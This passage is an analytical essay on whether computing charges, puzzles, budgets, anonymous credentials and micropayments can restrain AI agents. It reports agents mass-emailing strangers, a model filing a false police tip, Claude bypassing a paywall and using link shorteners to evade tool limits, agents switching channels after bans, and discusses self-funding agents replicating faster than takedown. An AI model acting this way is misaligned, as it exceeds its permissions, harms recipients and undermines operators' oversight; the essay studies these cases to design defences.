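| Model | Solved | Tokens per attempt | Tokens per correct answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 37% | 400 | 1,100 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 50% | 3,400 | 6,800 |
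| o3 | 61% | 4,500 | 7,400 |
| o3-mini | 57% | 4,800 | 8,400 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 37% | 5,000 | 13,500 |

GPT-4o, which does not reason at length, solved as many puzzles as R1 with a twelfth of the tokens. If an attacker can try again after a failure, GPT-4o is the best choice in the table. Requiring three correct answers in a row would not change that. GPT-4o would pass only one time in 20, but it would still use only about 24,000 tokens on average to get a pass, compared with 59,000 for o3. The site could limit the number of attempts, but an attacker with a thousand fake identities would get a thousand times as many attempts as an honest agent.

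A weak model could also use a word list, because seven known letters out of ten will usually identify a word. Kumar and colleagues did not test this. They found that showing models many solved puzzles raised the success rate by three to five percentage points, and that training models on the puzzles had mixed results.

Harder puzzles mostly make models fail more often, rather than do much more work. On the graded samples, o3 used 4,400 tokens for an easy puzzle and 5,800 for a hard one, but its success rate fell from 87.5% to 30%. GPT-4o and o3-mini solved none of the hard ones, partly because a puzzle counted as hard only if weaker models had failed it. With hashing, by contrast, each extra zero required doubles the work, and even a slow computer finishes eventually. A site that wants more computation from a model would do better to set more puzzles than harder ones.

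### Reusing prepared puzzles

A site can reduce its costs by using each puzzle many times, but an attacker can then store the answers. Suppose the site has N puzzles and picks one at random for each request. After making m requests, an attacker has seen a fraction of about 1 − e^(−m/N) of the puzzles. With 100,000 puzzles, that is 63% after 100,000 requests and 95% after 300,000. If each puzzle takes Luna 5,000 tokens, solving all of them once costs $250.

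The crawlers at kernel.org, which fetched about 2 million pages of code changes a day, would make 300,000 requests in less than four hours. After that, they would get nearly every page without solving a new puzzle until the site replaced its puzzles. They could also share the answers with other crawlers.

The site could instead write a new puzzle for each page. At a ratio of 9.2, a puzzle that takes 5,000 tokens to solve takes about 540 to write, which would cost 0.027 cents with Luna. That is about 36 times the cost of producing the page on kernel.org's servers, at the same rented-processor price as before. Writing puzzles for 2 million pages a day would cost $540 a day.

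The crawlers' operators would have to pay far more, about $5,000 a day. Solving a difficulty-5 hash puzzle for each of the same pages would use half of one processor core. So word puzzles could make bulk scraping expensive, which Anubis cannot do, if the site can afford a constant supply of new ones.

Kumar and colleagues concede that producing the puzzles is still too expensive for many sites, which prevents wide use. They expect large firms, such as AI companies, to supply puzzles as a service. They also acknowledge that reasoning gates would increase energy use for both sites and agents, and suggest looking for puzzles whose answers are useful to someone.

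The paper leaves open how well the gates would hold up against well-funded attackers, such as the AI companies whose crawlers overload websites. A company that runs its own models doesn't pay the list price for tokens, so it could solve the puzzles more cheaply than almost any honest user.

### Falling prices and stolen tokens

When models get cheaper, a charge in tokens falls at the same rate. Luna costs at most half as much as its predecessor, so a 5,000-token puzzle that now costs 0.25 cents would have cost at least 0.5 cents before the price cut. The cut would not have changed the cost of a hash puzzle. The site could compensate by setting twice as many puzzles, but this would double the bill for an honest user whose agent runs on a model that had not become cheaper.

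Stolen accounts are a worse problem for reasoning gates than for hashing, because someone with a stolen key to a language model can solve word puzzles at the victim's expense.

### Admitting agents and keeping out scripts

*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, 2026) uses a similar test for a different purpose, to help websites admit agents and turn away simple scripts, which can submit junk in bulk without paying for a model. A visitor has to show that a language model is involved, much as a CAPTCHA is meant to show that a person is.

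The test is a reading exercise of 591 to 1,090 words. An ordinary program fills the gaps in a prepared report with random names and numbers, then works out the answer from those numbers. One report describes measurements on six enzymes, drugs and receptors, and the question is which of two receptors had the higher value of a quantity called IC50. The report includes other figures as distractions, and an early paragraph wrongly suggests that the two receptors behave alike.

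Eight small models from 2026 answered 772 of 800 questions correctly, or 96.5%. The worst scored 85% and two scored 100%. Typical response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds, and a test took 1,647 tokens on average, more than 90% of them for reading the report. Xu and Li also wrote two scripts. One looked for text near the words in the question and scored 21%, and the other searched for fixed sentence patterns and scored 4%.

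The site uses a third of a millisecond of processor time to put together a report and check the reply. Answering the report with Luna would cost about 0.022 cents, roughly 60,000 times the cost of that processor time, so Xu and Li largely avoid the problem of the nine-to-one ratio.

However, Xu and Li's method works only if its 40 report templates and 291 questions stay secret, because somebody who knew them could write a program that answers the questions without a model. An attacker could also reconstruct the templates by collecting enough reports, so they advise replacing the templates regularly.

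The two scripts are also a weak test of what a determined programmer could do. In the receptor example, the two values appear in neighbouring sentences, each with its receptor's name, so a better script might well find them. Even the script that scored 21% would pass after about five attempts, at three milliseconds each. Requiring three correct answers in a row would reduce its chance of passing to about 1%, but a model with the average score would then fail one time in ten.

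A stricter test can shut out good agents. In their earlier design, Xu and colleagues gave Claude Code, a strong coding agent, three linked reports per session, with 15 seconds for each. The 20 sessions produced 47 rounds instead of 60 because some ended early on wrong answers, so at least seven sessions must have failed. Xu and colleagues also warn that a tight time limit can exclude honest agents that use smaller models or slower services.

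### What happened on Moltbook

Moltbook, a social network for AI agents that opened in January 2026, has tried requiring agents to solve a puzzle for each post. According to *Behavioral Determinants of Deployed AI Agents in Social Networks* (2026), an agent has five minutes to solve an arithmetic problem written in garbled words. After ten failures, Moltbook suspends the account.

But the puzzle doesn't require a language model. Elyan Labs (2026) reports that its small program *moltbook-verify* solves about 70% of the puzzles without one. At that rate, an account would publish about 23 posts before its tenth failure, and a spammer could then open another account. Elyan Labs also says that many of the small models hobbyists run on their own computers fail on the garbled text.

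Deleting spam after it appears has worked well for Moltbook. Chen, Guan and colleagues (2026) found in *OpenClaw AI Agents as Informal Learners at Moltbook* that Moltbook removed 57,093 posts in mid-February, most of them attempts to create cryptocurrency. The deletions reduced the share of spam among posts from the three worst days from 62.6% to 1%.

Browser Use, which makes software for agents that browse the web, also tried having agents solve a garbled arithmetic problem to sign up. Secilmis reports in *Prove You Are a Robot* that the company retired this method in August 2026. Customers now create a key and give it to their agent, or the agent pays in cryptocurrency.

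### One pass, many actions

Xu and Li warn that a visitor can use a language model to pass the test and then let a script do everything else. The more actions one pass covers, the less the test adds to the cost of each. Kumar and colleagues' design has the same weakness, because an agent that solves the puzzles can get an access pass for the rest of the session. With Luna, even their 46,000-token session costs only 0.0023 cents a page if the pass covers 1,000 pages. Anubis's week-long pass likewise spreads the work of its hash puzzle over many page visits.

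The next table shows how short a pass would have to be. It uses the margins assumed earlier for mass posting (0.025 cents a post) and scraping with an agent (0.04 cents a page), and it assumes that Luna can solve each test with the number of tokens shown:

| Test | Cost with Luna | Most posts a pass can cover | Most pages a pass can cover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading test, 1,647 tokens | 0.022 cents | None | None |
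| One word puzzle, 5,000 tokens | 0.25 cents | 9 | 6 |
| Session of word puzzles, 46,000 tokens | 2.3 cents | 91 | 57 |

The reading test would not quite deter either activity even if a site required it for every action. This fits Xu and Li's aim of keeping the cost to agents low. They leave open whether the test would cost abusers enough to matter. They recommend that each pass have an expiry date and a cap on use, and that it work only for one visitor and a limited set of actions.

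A short pass is also expensive for honest users. An agent that fetches 2,000 pages a day would have to solve 334 word puzzles if each pass covered six pages. Solving them with Sol would add about $17 to a daily bill of $50. Luna could solve them for 84 cents a day, but at 17 seconds each, the puzzles would still delay the agent by an hour and a half a day.

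## Would a charge restrain an agent that is itself misaligned?

People who misuse agents compare what an action earns with what it costs, so a charge larger than their profit per action gives them a reason to stop. A misaligned agent does harm that its operator did not intend, and there may be nobody making that comparison, because the operator may not know about the action and the agent may have no reason to care about the charge.

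A charge could restrain a misaligned agent in two ways. It could change what the agent chooses to do, if the agent weighs the computing time an action requires against what the action achieves. It could also limit how fast the agent can act, whatever its goals, because each puzzle takes time to compute.

### Changing a choice or capping a rate

A charge deters an agent from an action only if the agent gives more weight to the expense than to how much the action advances its goal. If the operator told the agent to finish a job and never mentioned cost, the agent may give almost no weight to spending, and then no puzzle that honest users could tolerate would deter it.

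The agent also has to notice the charge. A browser solves an Anubis puzzle automatically, so a language model operating the browser sees a page that loads slowly, with no sign of a charge. Zakaria's coding agent noticed Anubis because the puzzle page blocked it.

Puzzles limit how fast an agent can act even if the charge doesn't influence its decisions. If each action needs a 43-second puzzle, an agent can take only about 2,000 actions a day per processor. This limit should restrain a misaligned agent more than a criminal using the same model, because the criminal can rent 100 processors, while the agent has only the machines its operator provides unless it finds a way to get more. But the limit makes no difference to an agent that would have taken fewer actions anyway.

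The operator usually pays for the computing, so the charge might lead the operator to check on the agent or switch it off, but only if the extra cost is noticeable. An operator who overlooks an unusually large bill for GPT-6.2 Sol will not notice the 2% that 43-second puzzles add.

### An agent stuck in a loop

Agents sometimes repeat an action without making progress. *Agents of Chaos*, a collection of eleven case studies, reports such loops, as well as uncontrolled resource use that resembled a denial-of-service attack.

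Suppose a stuck agent sends the same request to a website every five seconds, or 17,280 times a day. If each request requires a 43-second puzzle and the agent waits for the solution before continuing, it sends one every 48 seconds, or 1,800 a day. The puzzle slows the agent enough to remove about 90% of its load on the website.

Slowing the loop would also save the operator money. At 2.5 cents an action, model fees would fall from $432 to $45 a day, while the puzzles would add 86 cents.

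A rate cap works best on an agent stuck in a loop, because each step waits for the previous one and the agent isn't looking for a way around the puzzle. But if one access pass covers many requests, the loop runs at full speed after the first puzzle. And some loops, such as two agents on the same system endlessly answering each other, never reach a website that could set a puzzle.

### Hundreds of thank-you emails

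AI Village is a public experiment in which a non-profit called Sage gives language models their own computers and email accounts. On 22 December 2025, the organisers asked ten agents to do "as many (and as wonderful!) acts of kindness" as they could by the end of the week. An act counted only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it.

The agents began writing thank-you emails to strangers, mostly programmers and teachers. The project's own record, AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), puts the number at "hundreds" and gives no exact total. Its day-by-day summary, which was written by a language model and may contain mistakes, puts the tally of kind acts at 118 on Christmas Eve and 157 on Christmas Day. It is unclear whether that tally covers one agent or all ten.

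Few recipients were pleased. The programmer Dan Abramov asked one agent to tell the others that spamming people is not kind, and Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, replied "Stop." Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go language, complained furiously in public.

Willison (2025) reconstructed the email to Pike from the project's logs in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*. The agent, which ran on Claude Opus 4.5, reported at 18:37:38 that it had found Pike's address and at 18:43:34 that it had sent the email. It had sent two other emails that morning, US time, and the three went out 14 or 15 minutes apart.

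The table shows how much computing the puzzles would have required. It uses the Christmas Day tally and, since "hundreds" could mean more, a total of 300:

| Puzzle | Computing for 157 emails | Computing for 300 emails | Cost of 300 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 43 seconds | 1.9 hours | 3.6 hours | 14 cents |
| 346 seconds | 15 hours | 29 hours | $1.15 |

The 43-second puzzles for 157 emails, split evenly among ten agents, would take each agent 11 minutes over four days. If the agent that wrote to Pike had paused for every puzzle, the gap between its emails would have grown from about 14.5 minutes to 15.2, and it would have sent about 5% fewer emails.

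The agent could have kept working while the computer solved the puzzle, because a Hashcash stamp does not depend on the text of the email. The computer could have started once the agent had Pike's address and finished about five minutes before the email went out. Even the 346-second puzzle would have been solved roughly ten seconds before then.

So the charge would not have limited the agents, because they were not sending much mail by ordinary standards. Even if a single agent was responsible for all 157 acts, it averaged about 39 a day, fewer than the 60 messages a day sent by Laurie and Clayton's average honest machine. To halve the output of an agent that sends an email every 14.5 minutes, a puzzle running in the background would have to take 29 minutes, which would limit an honest machine to 50 messages a day.

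The same was true of an earlier episode that Willison describes, in which four of the project's agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks, or about five a day for each agent. The agents had made up most of the addresses.

The charge probably would not have changed the agents' choice either. Their goal was to do as many kind acts as possible, and Sage was paying. They were already spending far more on each email than a puzzle would have cost. The agent that wrote to Pike used the ordinary Gmail page, entered the subject and the text in separate sessions, and then checked that its sent folder had grown from 58 messages to 59. Each of those steps would cost as much as 50 puzzles, at the 2.5 cents assumed for one action with GPT-6.2 Sol.

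A faster agent would be easier to limit. An agent that sends mail through a program instead of clicking buttons might produce an email every five seconds. A 43-second puzzle would cut its output by almost 90%, but it could still send about 2,000 unwanted emails a day.

emailexpert's *When AI Kindness Feels Like Spam* argues that consent matters more than the sender's intentions, and that an email sent without a human decision is almost certainly spam. A solved puzzle is no evidence that a person has decided anything, or that the recipient wants the message. What stopped the agents was an instruction from the organisers on 26 December not to email anyone who had not contacted them first.

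### One false tip to the police

In other cases the harm comes from a single action. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes several unintended actions that Claude models took on real websites, which Anthropic judged to have had minimal impact. In one test, Anthropic had told Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out.

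One of those pages was about an unsolved murder and had a form for tips to the Philadelphia police. At 11:27 p.m. on 18 July 2026, the model used the form to say it remembered "seeing someone matching the description" in the area. The page did not describe the killer, according to the company's report as relayed in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

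According to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026), the tip went to spam and never reached the homicide investigators. Anthropic discovered the tip 72 days later, on 28 September, and told the police on 7 October.

A rate cap can't stop an agent that sends only one tip. A genuine witness also sends one, so any puzzle that lets the witness through also lets the agent through. A harder puzzle would deter the witness first, since a person may give up after a few minutes and a computer can keep working all night. The operator would not have noticed so little extra computation either.

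A visible price might have changed the model's choice. Its task did not depend on that particular form, so it might have picked something else to do. Anthropic had also told it never to make purchases, log in, create accounts, enter personal data or submit anything destructive. Nobody had thought to ban filling in forms, but if the form had charged one cent, the ban on purchases should have stopped the model. That ban would not have applied if the form had required solving a puzzle instead.

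Puzzles can slow down harmful acts that take many steps. ABC News also mentions three cases that Anthropic disclosed earlier in 2026, in which Claude reached the internet during a security test and got into the systems of real organisations. With 43-second puzzles, the 10,000 requests assumed earlier for a break-in would take an agent with one processor five days. That would give the defenders more time to notice it, but employees would face the same delays.

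### An agent that pays its own way

The operator's bill stops mattering if the agent earns its own money. Qu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Sovereign Agent*, examine how an AI system could keep itself running without a human sponsor. An agent can fund itself when its expected revenue R over some period, such as a week, covers its operating costs:

E[R] ≥ C_inf + C_tool + C_cloud + C_tx + C_retry

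The costs are for outside tools, rented computers and storage, transaction fees, failed attempts, and running the language model. If the agent takes n actions in that period and each requires a puzzle costing c, the right-hand side grows by n × c.

The charge then matters whatever the agent's goal is. An agent that weighs costs will avoid actions that aren't worth the charge, and one that ignores them may run out of money and stop. The charge restrains the agent if the total, n × c, exceeds the surplus the agent would otherwise have.

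Qu and colleagues cite two examples that allow a rough estimate of how much an agent could spend on puzzles. One agent published over 2,000 blog posts and earned about $200 in a week, or 10 cents a post. A different system reportedly costs about $1 an hour to run. An agent with that income and that running cost would spend $168 a week and have $32 left, or 1.6 cents a post. A 43-second puzzle for each post would cost it 96 cents a week. The puzzle would have to take 24 minutes to use up the $32, but on the earlier assumptions, honest posters could tolerate at most 3.6 minutes.

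So a tolerable puzzle would stop only agents that barely break even, and better agents will have larger surpluses. Qu and colleagues wrote in April 2026 that there was little evidence of agents supporting themselves for long. They cited the Remote Labor Index, a test of real freelance projects, on which leading agents had completed 2.5% of the work to a professional standard. In November 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. That score doesn't show that the agent could make a profit, because the test doesn't subtract the cost of running the model.

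A possible real case appeared in September 2026, when the security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from a sender who claimed to be an autonomous Claude agent (*AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*). Somebody had supposedly given it a rented server and $4.75 and told it to turn the money into $10 within 24 hours. Schneier agreed with a reader that a person might have written the email.

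The sender listed the obstacles it met in the first twenty hours. Many sites required a CAPTCHA. Others rejected its IP address because it belonged to a data centre, or deleted its post because the account was too new. Payment services took two days to pay out. Reddit's sign-up page needed a full browser, which did not fit in the server's two gigabytes of memory alongside the agent. On a job market for AI agents, the only task it could finish in time required a $13.27 stake for a $10.50 prize.

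If the account is true, shortages of money and memory limited the agent, but requiring a puzzle for each action would hardly have added to those shortages. The account mentions seven outgoing emails, and 43-second puzzles for all of them would have taken five minutes. At 4 cents an hour for computing, $4.75 would have paid for about 9,900 such puzzles.

### Who controls the computing?

Arbel, Goldstein and Salib (2026) argue in *How to Count AIs* that resources are a way to influence any AI agent, whatever its goal. An agent needs money and energy to get things done, and it cannot run without computing power. They call this the resource constraint thesis and base a legal proposal on it.

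One proposal is a new kind of company called an "A-corp". Identifiable people would own it, AI agents would run it, and it would hold the money and computing power that the agents use. If the agents caused harm, the company would have to pay damages, leaving the agents less for their own goals, so they would have a reason to obey the law even if they did not care about it. A company whose agents wasted its resources would eventually run out and disappear.

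The argument is convincing for agents with long-term plans. It is weaker for a single step such as the false police tip, for which the agent already had everything it needed.

It also gives little support to puzzles. Damages fall only on agents that cause harm, but a puzzle requires the same computation before a harmless action as before a harmful one, so it gives an agent no reason to prefer the harmless one.

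A website can set a puzzle that takes the agent 43 seconds of processor time, but the agent can avoid it by going elsewhere. The company that runs the agent's servers can stop it altogether. Qu and colleagues point out that a self-funding agent usually still depends on one host or one account, so shutting that down disables the agent however much money it has. The rate cap also depends on the server company, which decides how many processors the agent can use for puzzles.

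The host would lose this power if the agent could copy itself to new servers faster than people shut the copies down. Qu and colleagues write this condition as λ_spawn > λ_takedown. A puzzle could slow the copying if hosting companies required new customers to solve one. Suppose each copy has one processor and must solve the 57-minute account puzzle before it can rent another server. Each copy could then make at most 25 more a day, and the number of copies would shrink if hosts shut copies down in less than 57 minutes on average. An agent that could afford more processors would copy itself faster.

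People can also lose control over an agent's money. Nobody can freeze a cryptocurrency wallet without its key, so an agent that holds the only key can keep spending. Qu and colleagues expect that developers will at first prefer wallets that give them a share of the income. A developer who shares one wallet with the agent's copies can also stop the copies by withdrawing the money.

### How agents might respond to a charge

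An agent might find a way around the charge. Agents have already got around other restrictions, though none of the reported cases involved a puzzle. Curi and Isenstadt (2026) reported one case in *Anthropic's Claude bypassed a paywall to access Georgia voter data without authorization*. Claude was collecting public data for a statistics project inside Anthropic. It found that an old version of a Georgia state website gave visitors an access pass and used one to get election figures that normally cost a fee, according to the company's statements in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Confirms Claude Bypassed Georgia Paywall to Access Vote Count Data* (2026).

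Georgia's secretary of state's office disputes this, saying the data was available free on a public site, according to Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's Claude AI Reached Georgia's Election Data* (2026). Anthropic says the agent got around a charge, but that doesn't establish that the agent took this route because of the charge.

Anthropic's October report also describes Claude using link-shortening services to get around limits in its tool for fetching web pages. In AI Village, the agents turned to GitHub after the organisers banned unsolicited email. Within 37 minutes of that ban, they had started preparing contributions to other people's software, and the organisers banned those too. An agent facing a puzzle on email might switch to web forms or comments that have none, but that is an inference. Willison notes that an agent with full access to a computer could also open a free email account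 elsewhere.

A charge for each action might also lead agents to do more with each one, though this too is an inference. That would sometimes be welcome. For example, the load on Kernel.org's servers would be far lower if crawlers copied the whole repository at once. But an agent trying to persuade people to send money might write fewer messages and research each victim more thoroughly, which could make each message more harmful.

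A short puzzle could make honest behaviour easier. According to the email that Schneier published, websites block bots that identify themselves just as they block bots that hide, so bots have a reason to hide. One of Schneier's readers suggested letting agents choose between a CAPTCHA, a proof-of-work puzzle and a payment of $0.00001, which is about the cost of a one-second puzzle. Agents that can get in for so little would have less reason to pose as people, though nobody has reported testing this.

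Most worryingly, puzzles could give agents another reason to acquire computing power. If every action takes 43 seconds of processor time, a second processor doubles the number of actions an agent can take in a day. Claude has shown some of the necessary ability, since one category in Anthropic's report is exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server. The motive is an inference from the resource constraint thesis. It would probably be weak for now, because an agent that had to find its own computing power would need far more of it to run a strong language model than to solve the puzzles.

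## Which other limits on AI agents do better?

Instead of requiring puzzles, websites can set quotas, charge fees or hold deposits, and operators can limit what their own agents may spend. We can compare these limits by asking whether they burden abuse more than honest use, whether an attacker can steal or fake what is required, how much they burden honest users, and whether those users have to identify themselves. Puzzles do well only on the last question, because nobody needs an account to solve one. They take the same amount of computation whether or not an action is harmful, attackers can solve them on hijacked computers, and honest users have to wait.

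### Budgets set by the operator

An operator can cap the tokens an agent uses, the money it spends and the number of times it calls each tool. Software outside the agent keeps count and refuses further calls once the agent reaches a limit. In AI Village, a limit of one email to a stranger per agent per day would have allowed the ten agents at most 40 thank-you emails in four days. A ban on submitting web forms would have stopped the false tip to the Philadelphia police.

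A spending cap works well on an agent stuck in a loop. With a daily budget of $50, the agent in the earlier example would have stopped after 2.8 hours instead of spending $432 a day on model fees.

The cap has to take effect before the agent acts. In *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, Foster (2026) points out that operating systems usually stop a program only after it has exceeded a limit. By then, an agent may already have spent the money or done something irreversible. Foster wants software that predicts what a step will use, and agents that simplify their work as the budget runs low.

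Crude caps waste money. In *Teaming Up with AI*, Immorlica and Talgam-Cohen (2026) mention a student who accidentally used up a whole course's token budget, but also users who hit a provider's limit and paid for answers that broke off halfway. They describe an experiment in which a model estimated how much each part of a project would gain from more money, and an ordinary algorithm used those estimates to divide the budget. This preserved more of the project's quality than letting the model divide the money itself, especially when the budget was tight.

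Budgets do not require websites to check identities, and they burden honest users little. An operator who wants an agent to do harm will not set one, but the model company can set one on the operator's account. A $500 daily cap would limit a thief with a stolen key to $500 a day, though it would also stop the customer's own agents once the thief had reached it.

In *Virtual Agent Economies*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) discuss a separate currency for AI agents. People could buy it to give an agent a certain amount of computing or a "real-world action budget". The separate currency is meant to keep a crash among fast-trading agents from spreading to the human economy. The researchers warn that agents with more money and computing power would get better deals. A successful fraudster could also buy a large budget. Giving everyone the same allowance would prevent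 that, but somebody would have to check that nobody collected it twice.

### Quotas for signed identities

Websites cannot rely on operators to set budgets, so they need limits of their own. A site can set a quota on requests from each visitor, but only if it can recognise the visitor. Web Bot Auth is a proposed standard for recognising agents. Akamai, which delivers web pages for other companies, explains that the agent's operator publishes a public key at a known web address. The agent signs each request with the matching private key, and the website uses the public key to check the signature. A crawler that copies another program's name still cannot produce that program's signature without the private key.

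The site can then allow each operator, say, 16,000 requests a day. That is eight times as many as an honest agent making 2,000 a day needs, and the agent doesn't have to solve any puzzles.

Meunier and Major (2026) explain in *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* that a signature shows somebody with the right key signed the request, but not that the agent is harmless. An operator can also abandon one web address and set up another. They don't try to prevent this because the standard is for honest agents that want sites to recognise them. An attacker could therefore get a fresh quota with each new address. Sites can give unknown addresses a small quota, much as mail servers do with senders who have no reputation.

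A thief can use a stolen key until its owner replaces it. Xu and Li add that a simple script can sign requests with an agent's key just as well as a language model can.

Thousands of honest users may share one signature. If a site blocks an AI company's agents after an attack by one customer, it blocks all the other customers too. Signing each customer's requests separately would solve this, but websites could then track individual people.

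Few agents sign their requests so far. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026) examined 30 agents and found that only OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent did, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets technical standards for the internet, later adopted the signing standard as a working-group document on 1 September 2026, according to *terms.txt* (2026), a proposal for a related standard.

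### One anonymous credential, step by step

An anonymous credential lets a website limit each user without learning who the user is. Cloudflare's *Anonymous credentials* (2025) explains how the company, which filters traffic for many websites, would use them for AI agents. One design comes from Schlesinger, Katz and Faz-Hernandez (2026), in *Anonymous Credit Tokens* (these "tokens" are credentials, not units of text). With a credential worth three requests, it works like this:

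1. The user logs in to the AI company that runs the agent. The company confirms to the issuer of the credentials that this user may have one.
2. The agent's software picks a long random number, called a nullifier, and sends it to the issuer in disguised form. The issuer signs a credential that contains this number and three credits.
3. To request a page, the software reveals the nullifier. It also proves that the issuer signed the credential and that at least one credit is left, without revealing how many.
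4. The website checks the proof and looks for the nullifier in its list of used ones. If the number is already there, the website refuses the request.
5. Otherwise, the website delivers the page and signs a new credential with two credits and a new nullifier. Both numbers are disguised, so the website cannot tell later that the same user has returned.
6. After three requests, the balance is zero and the software can no longer produce the proof.

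The proof in step 3 relies on binary numbers. Four binary digits can represent any whole number from 0 to 15 (12 is 1100, or 8 + 4), but no negative number. The software proves that the hidden balance after the payment can be written this way, so it cannot be below zero. The website checks the proof without seeing the digits.

Step 5 lets the website treat abuse differently from honest use. It can deduct many credits for a suspicious request, or take away all the remaining credits by refusing to sign a new credential. A puzzle cannot do this, because the attacker has already solved it by the time the request arrives.

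The credentials require little computation. In Cloudflare's measurements, each use took about 2.2 milliseconds on the user's side and 1.8 on the website's. An agent that makes 2,000 requests a day would need 4.5 seconds of computing time for its credentials, whereas 43-second puzzles would occupy a processor all day. But the agent has to wait for each new credential before making its next request.

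Another design, ARC, allows simultaneous requests. The IETF group stopped work on it on 22 July 2026, according to the public record of Faz Hernandez, Yun and Wood's *Privacy Pass Issuance Protocol for Anonymous Rate-Limited Credentials* (2026). The group had found no attractive version that would keep users anonymous even against a future quantum computer.

Anonymous credentials for agents are still at the trial stage. Cloudflare has published a working demonstration, and Schlesinger reported in the slides *Anonymous Credit Tokens* that Cloudflare and Google were exploring their use to limit AI agents.

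### What a credential costs an attacker

A quota is only as strong as the rule for issuing credentials. With a quota of 16,000 requests a day per credential, the crawlers at kernel.org would have needed 125 credentials to fetch their 2 million commit pages a day. If the issuer gave one to anybody with an email address, the crawlers' operators could easily have obtained that many. *Anonymous Bot Authentication* (Rescorla and Barnes, 2026) gives the example of an issuer that requires $100 from each applicant. At that price, the 125 credentials would have cost $12,500.

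A $100 credential may still be cheap for an attacker who can keep it for years. The price matters more if websites revoke credentials after abuse. If a replacement costs $1, mass posting at the margins assumed earlier becomes unprofitable when websites revoke each credential after fewer than 4,000 posts on average. Personalised fraud earns 20 cents a message, so websites would have to revoke each credential after fewer than five messages on average to make it unprofitable.

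Attackers can also use other people's credentials. Malware could spend a computer owner's credits, just as it could use the owner's processor to solve puzzles. The owner may then lose access to websites without having done anything wrong.

Anonymity makes some abuse harder to stop. Rescorla and Barnes note that a website cannot keep a list of banned agents if it cannot tell them apart, and that two agents that visit different sites can pool their quotas. Patterns that appear only over many visits also become harder to detect.

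### Who hands out the credentials?

Whoever issues credentials can decide who gets to use the web through an agent. In Cloudflare's current design, the issuer and the website must share a secret key, so a credential from Cloudflare works only at websites that use Cloudflare. People with no account at a recognised company might not get a credential.

Engineers at Google, Mozilla and Cloudflare have proposed a more open system. In Schlesinger, Jackson and Meunier's *Moderation of unLinkable Endorsements (MoLE) Architecture* (2026), a website chooses several organisations it trusts to vouch for visitors. An organisation might vouch for its paying customers, or for anyone who solves a CAPTCHA. The visitor proves that one of these organisations has vouched for them, without revealing which. A website accepts each endorsement only once, so a visitor who has used up a quota cannot get another by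 reusing the same endorsement.

This reduces the power of any single issuer. But Rescorla and Barnes expect demand from agents for a few credentials that work nearly everywhere, which would favour a few large issuers.

The MoLE proposal also deals with agents whose users meant no harm. If an agent breaks a site's rules, the site can reduce the user's remaining access without learning the user's name, which gives the user a reason to supervise the agent. But for a single act such as the false police tip, the penalty comes after the harm.

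### Small payments for each request

Charging a fee doesn't require a trusted issuer of identities. In May 2025, the cryptocurrency company Coinbase introduced x402, a system for charging agents such fees. When an agent requests something, the server can reply with the code 402, "Payment Required", and a price. The agent signs a payment in USDC, a digital coin worth a dollar. An intermediary checks the signature and the agent's balance, then records the transfer on a public blockchain.

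A fee is the same for someone with a slow phone as for someone with fast graphics cards, and paying it takes about a second.

The fee can also be large enough to matter to a crawler. At a tenth of a cent a page, the 2 million commit pages would cost $2,000 a day, while solving a difficulty-5 puzzle for each page costs about 48 cents a day in processor time. Cloudflare's Pay Per Crawl service, which was still in beta in September 2026 according to *terms.txt*, lets websites charge known crawlers for each page. But the crawlers at kernel.org look like ordinary browsers, so the site would have to charge people as well or find another way to tell crawlers from people.

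Collecting small payments has become much cheaper since Levine criticized email postage. Bitquery's *The x402 protocol moved $2.6 billion last month* (2026) puts the typical payment on Base, one of the main blockchains for x402, at 0.6 cents, and about a fifth of that goes to delivery. Ling, Zhou and colleagues calculate in *How Agentic Is Agentic Commerce?* (2026) that delivering 136.7 million payments cost $355,583, or 0.26 cents each. A fee below about a tenth of a cent would therefore cost more to collect than it brought in. But even a tenth of a cent is four times the margin assumed for mass posting.

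Each message to a stranger would have to cost 20 cents to deter the personalised fraud in the earlier example. At that price, an honest person who writes to ten strangers a day would pay $60 a month.

Fees also create new opportunities for theft. Attackers can pay with stolen wallets, and they may be able to avoid paying. In *Free-Riding the Agentic Web*, Ling, Chen and colleagues (2026) tested official x402 software and found flaws that let callers get services without proper payment. In some tests, this worked every time. One cause is that a server may deliver before the payment is final. The researchers reported the flaws to the companies concerned.

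An agent can pay without an account, but its wallet must contain money, which excludes people who have none. The blockchain also records every payment publicly. The record omits names, but anyone who connects a wallet to a person can see what that person's agent has bought. If an agent buys the wrong thing, the law may not settle who is responsible, as Visa notes in its work on agent payments.

### How many agents really pay?

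Few x402 payments are clearly purchases by independent agents. Ling, Zhou and colleagues examined all 136.7 million x402 payments made on Base from September 2025 to June 2026, which were worth $44.1 million. About 21% of the payments were fictitious, for instance when a wallet paid itself, and another 64% moved money within a group of linked wallets. The researchers could trace only $187,861 to a service in the main public catalogue. At most $20.3 million was not provably fictitious, so the value of real trade lies between these two amounts.

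Visa and the data company Artemis reached a similar estimate by another method. They excluded payments they identified as tests or artificial trading and counted a total of $15.0 million from May 2025 to 21 April 2026.

Bitquery counted $2.59 billion in payments of this technical type in August 2026, but 88% of the money went through one service that moves coins between blockchains. Two repeating loops made up 83% of the small payments that looked like purchases by software. The rest came to about 2.2 million payments a month. The typical seller on Base earned $2.50 in August.

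### A fee and a deposit compared

A deposit charges abusers more than honest users, because honest users get their money back. An honest user who takes 10,000 actions in a month would pay $100 if each action carried a one-cent fee. If each action instead required a one-cent deposit, which the site returned after 30 days, the user would lose only the interest on $100 for 30 days, which is 41 cents at 5% a year.

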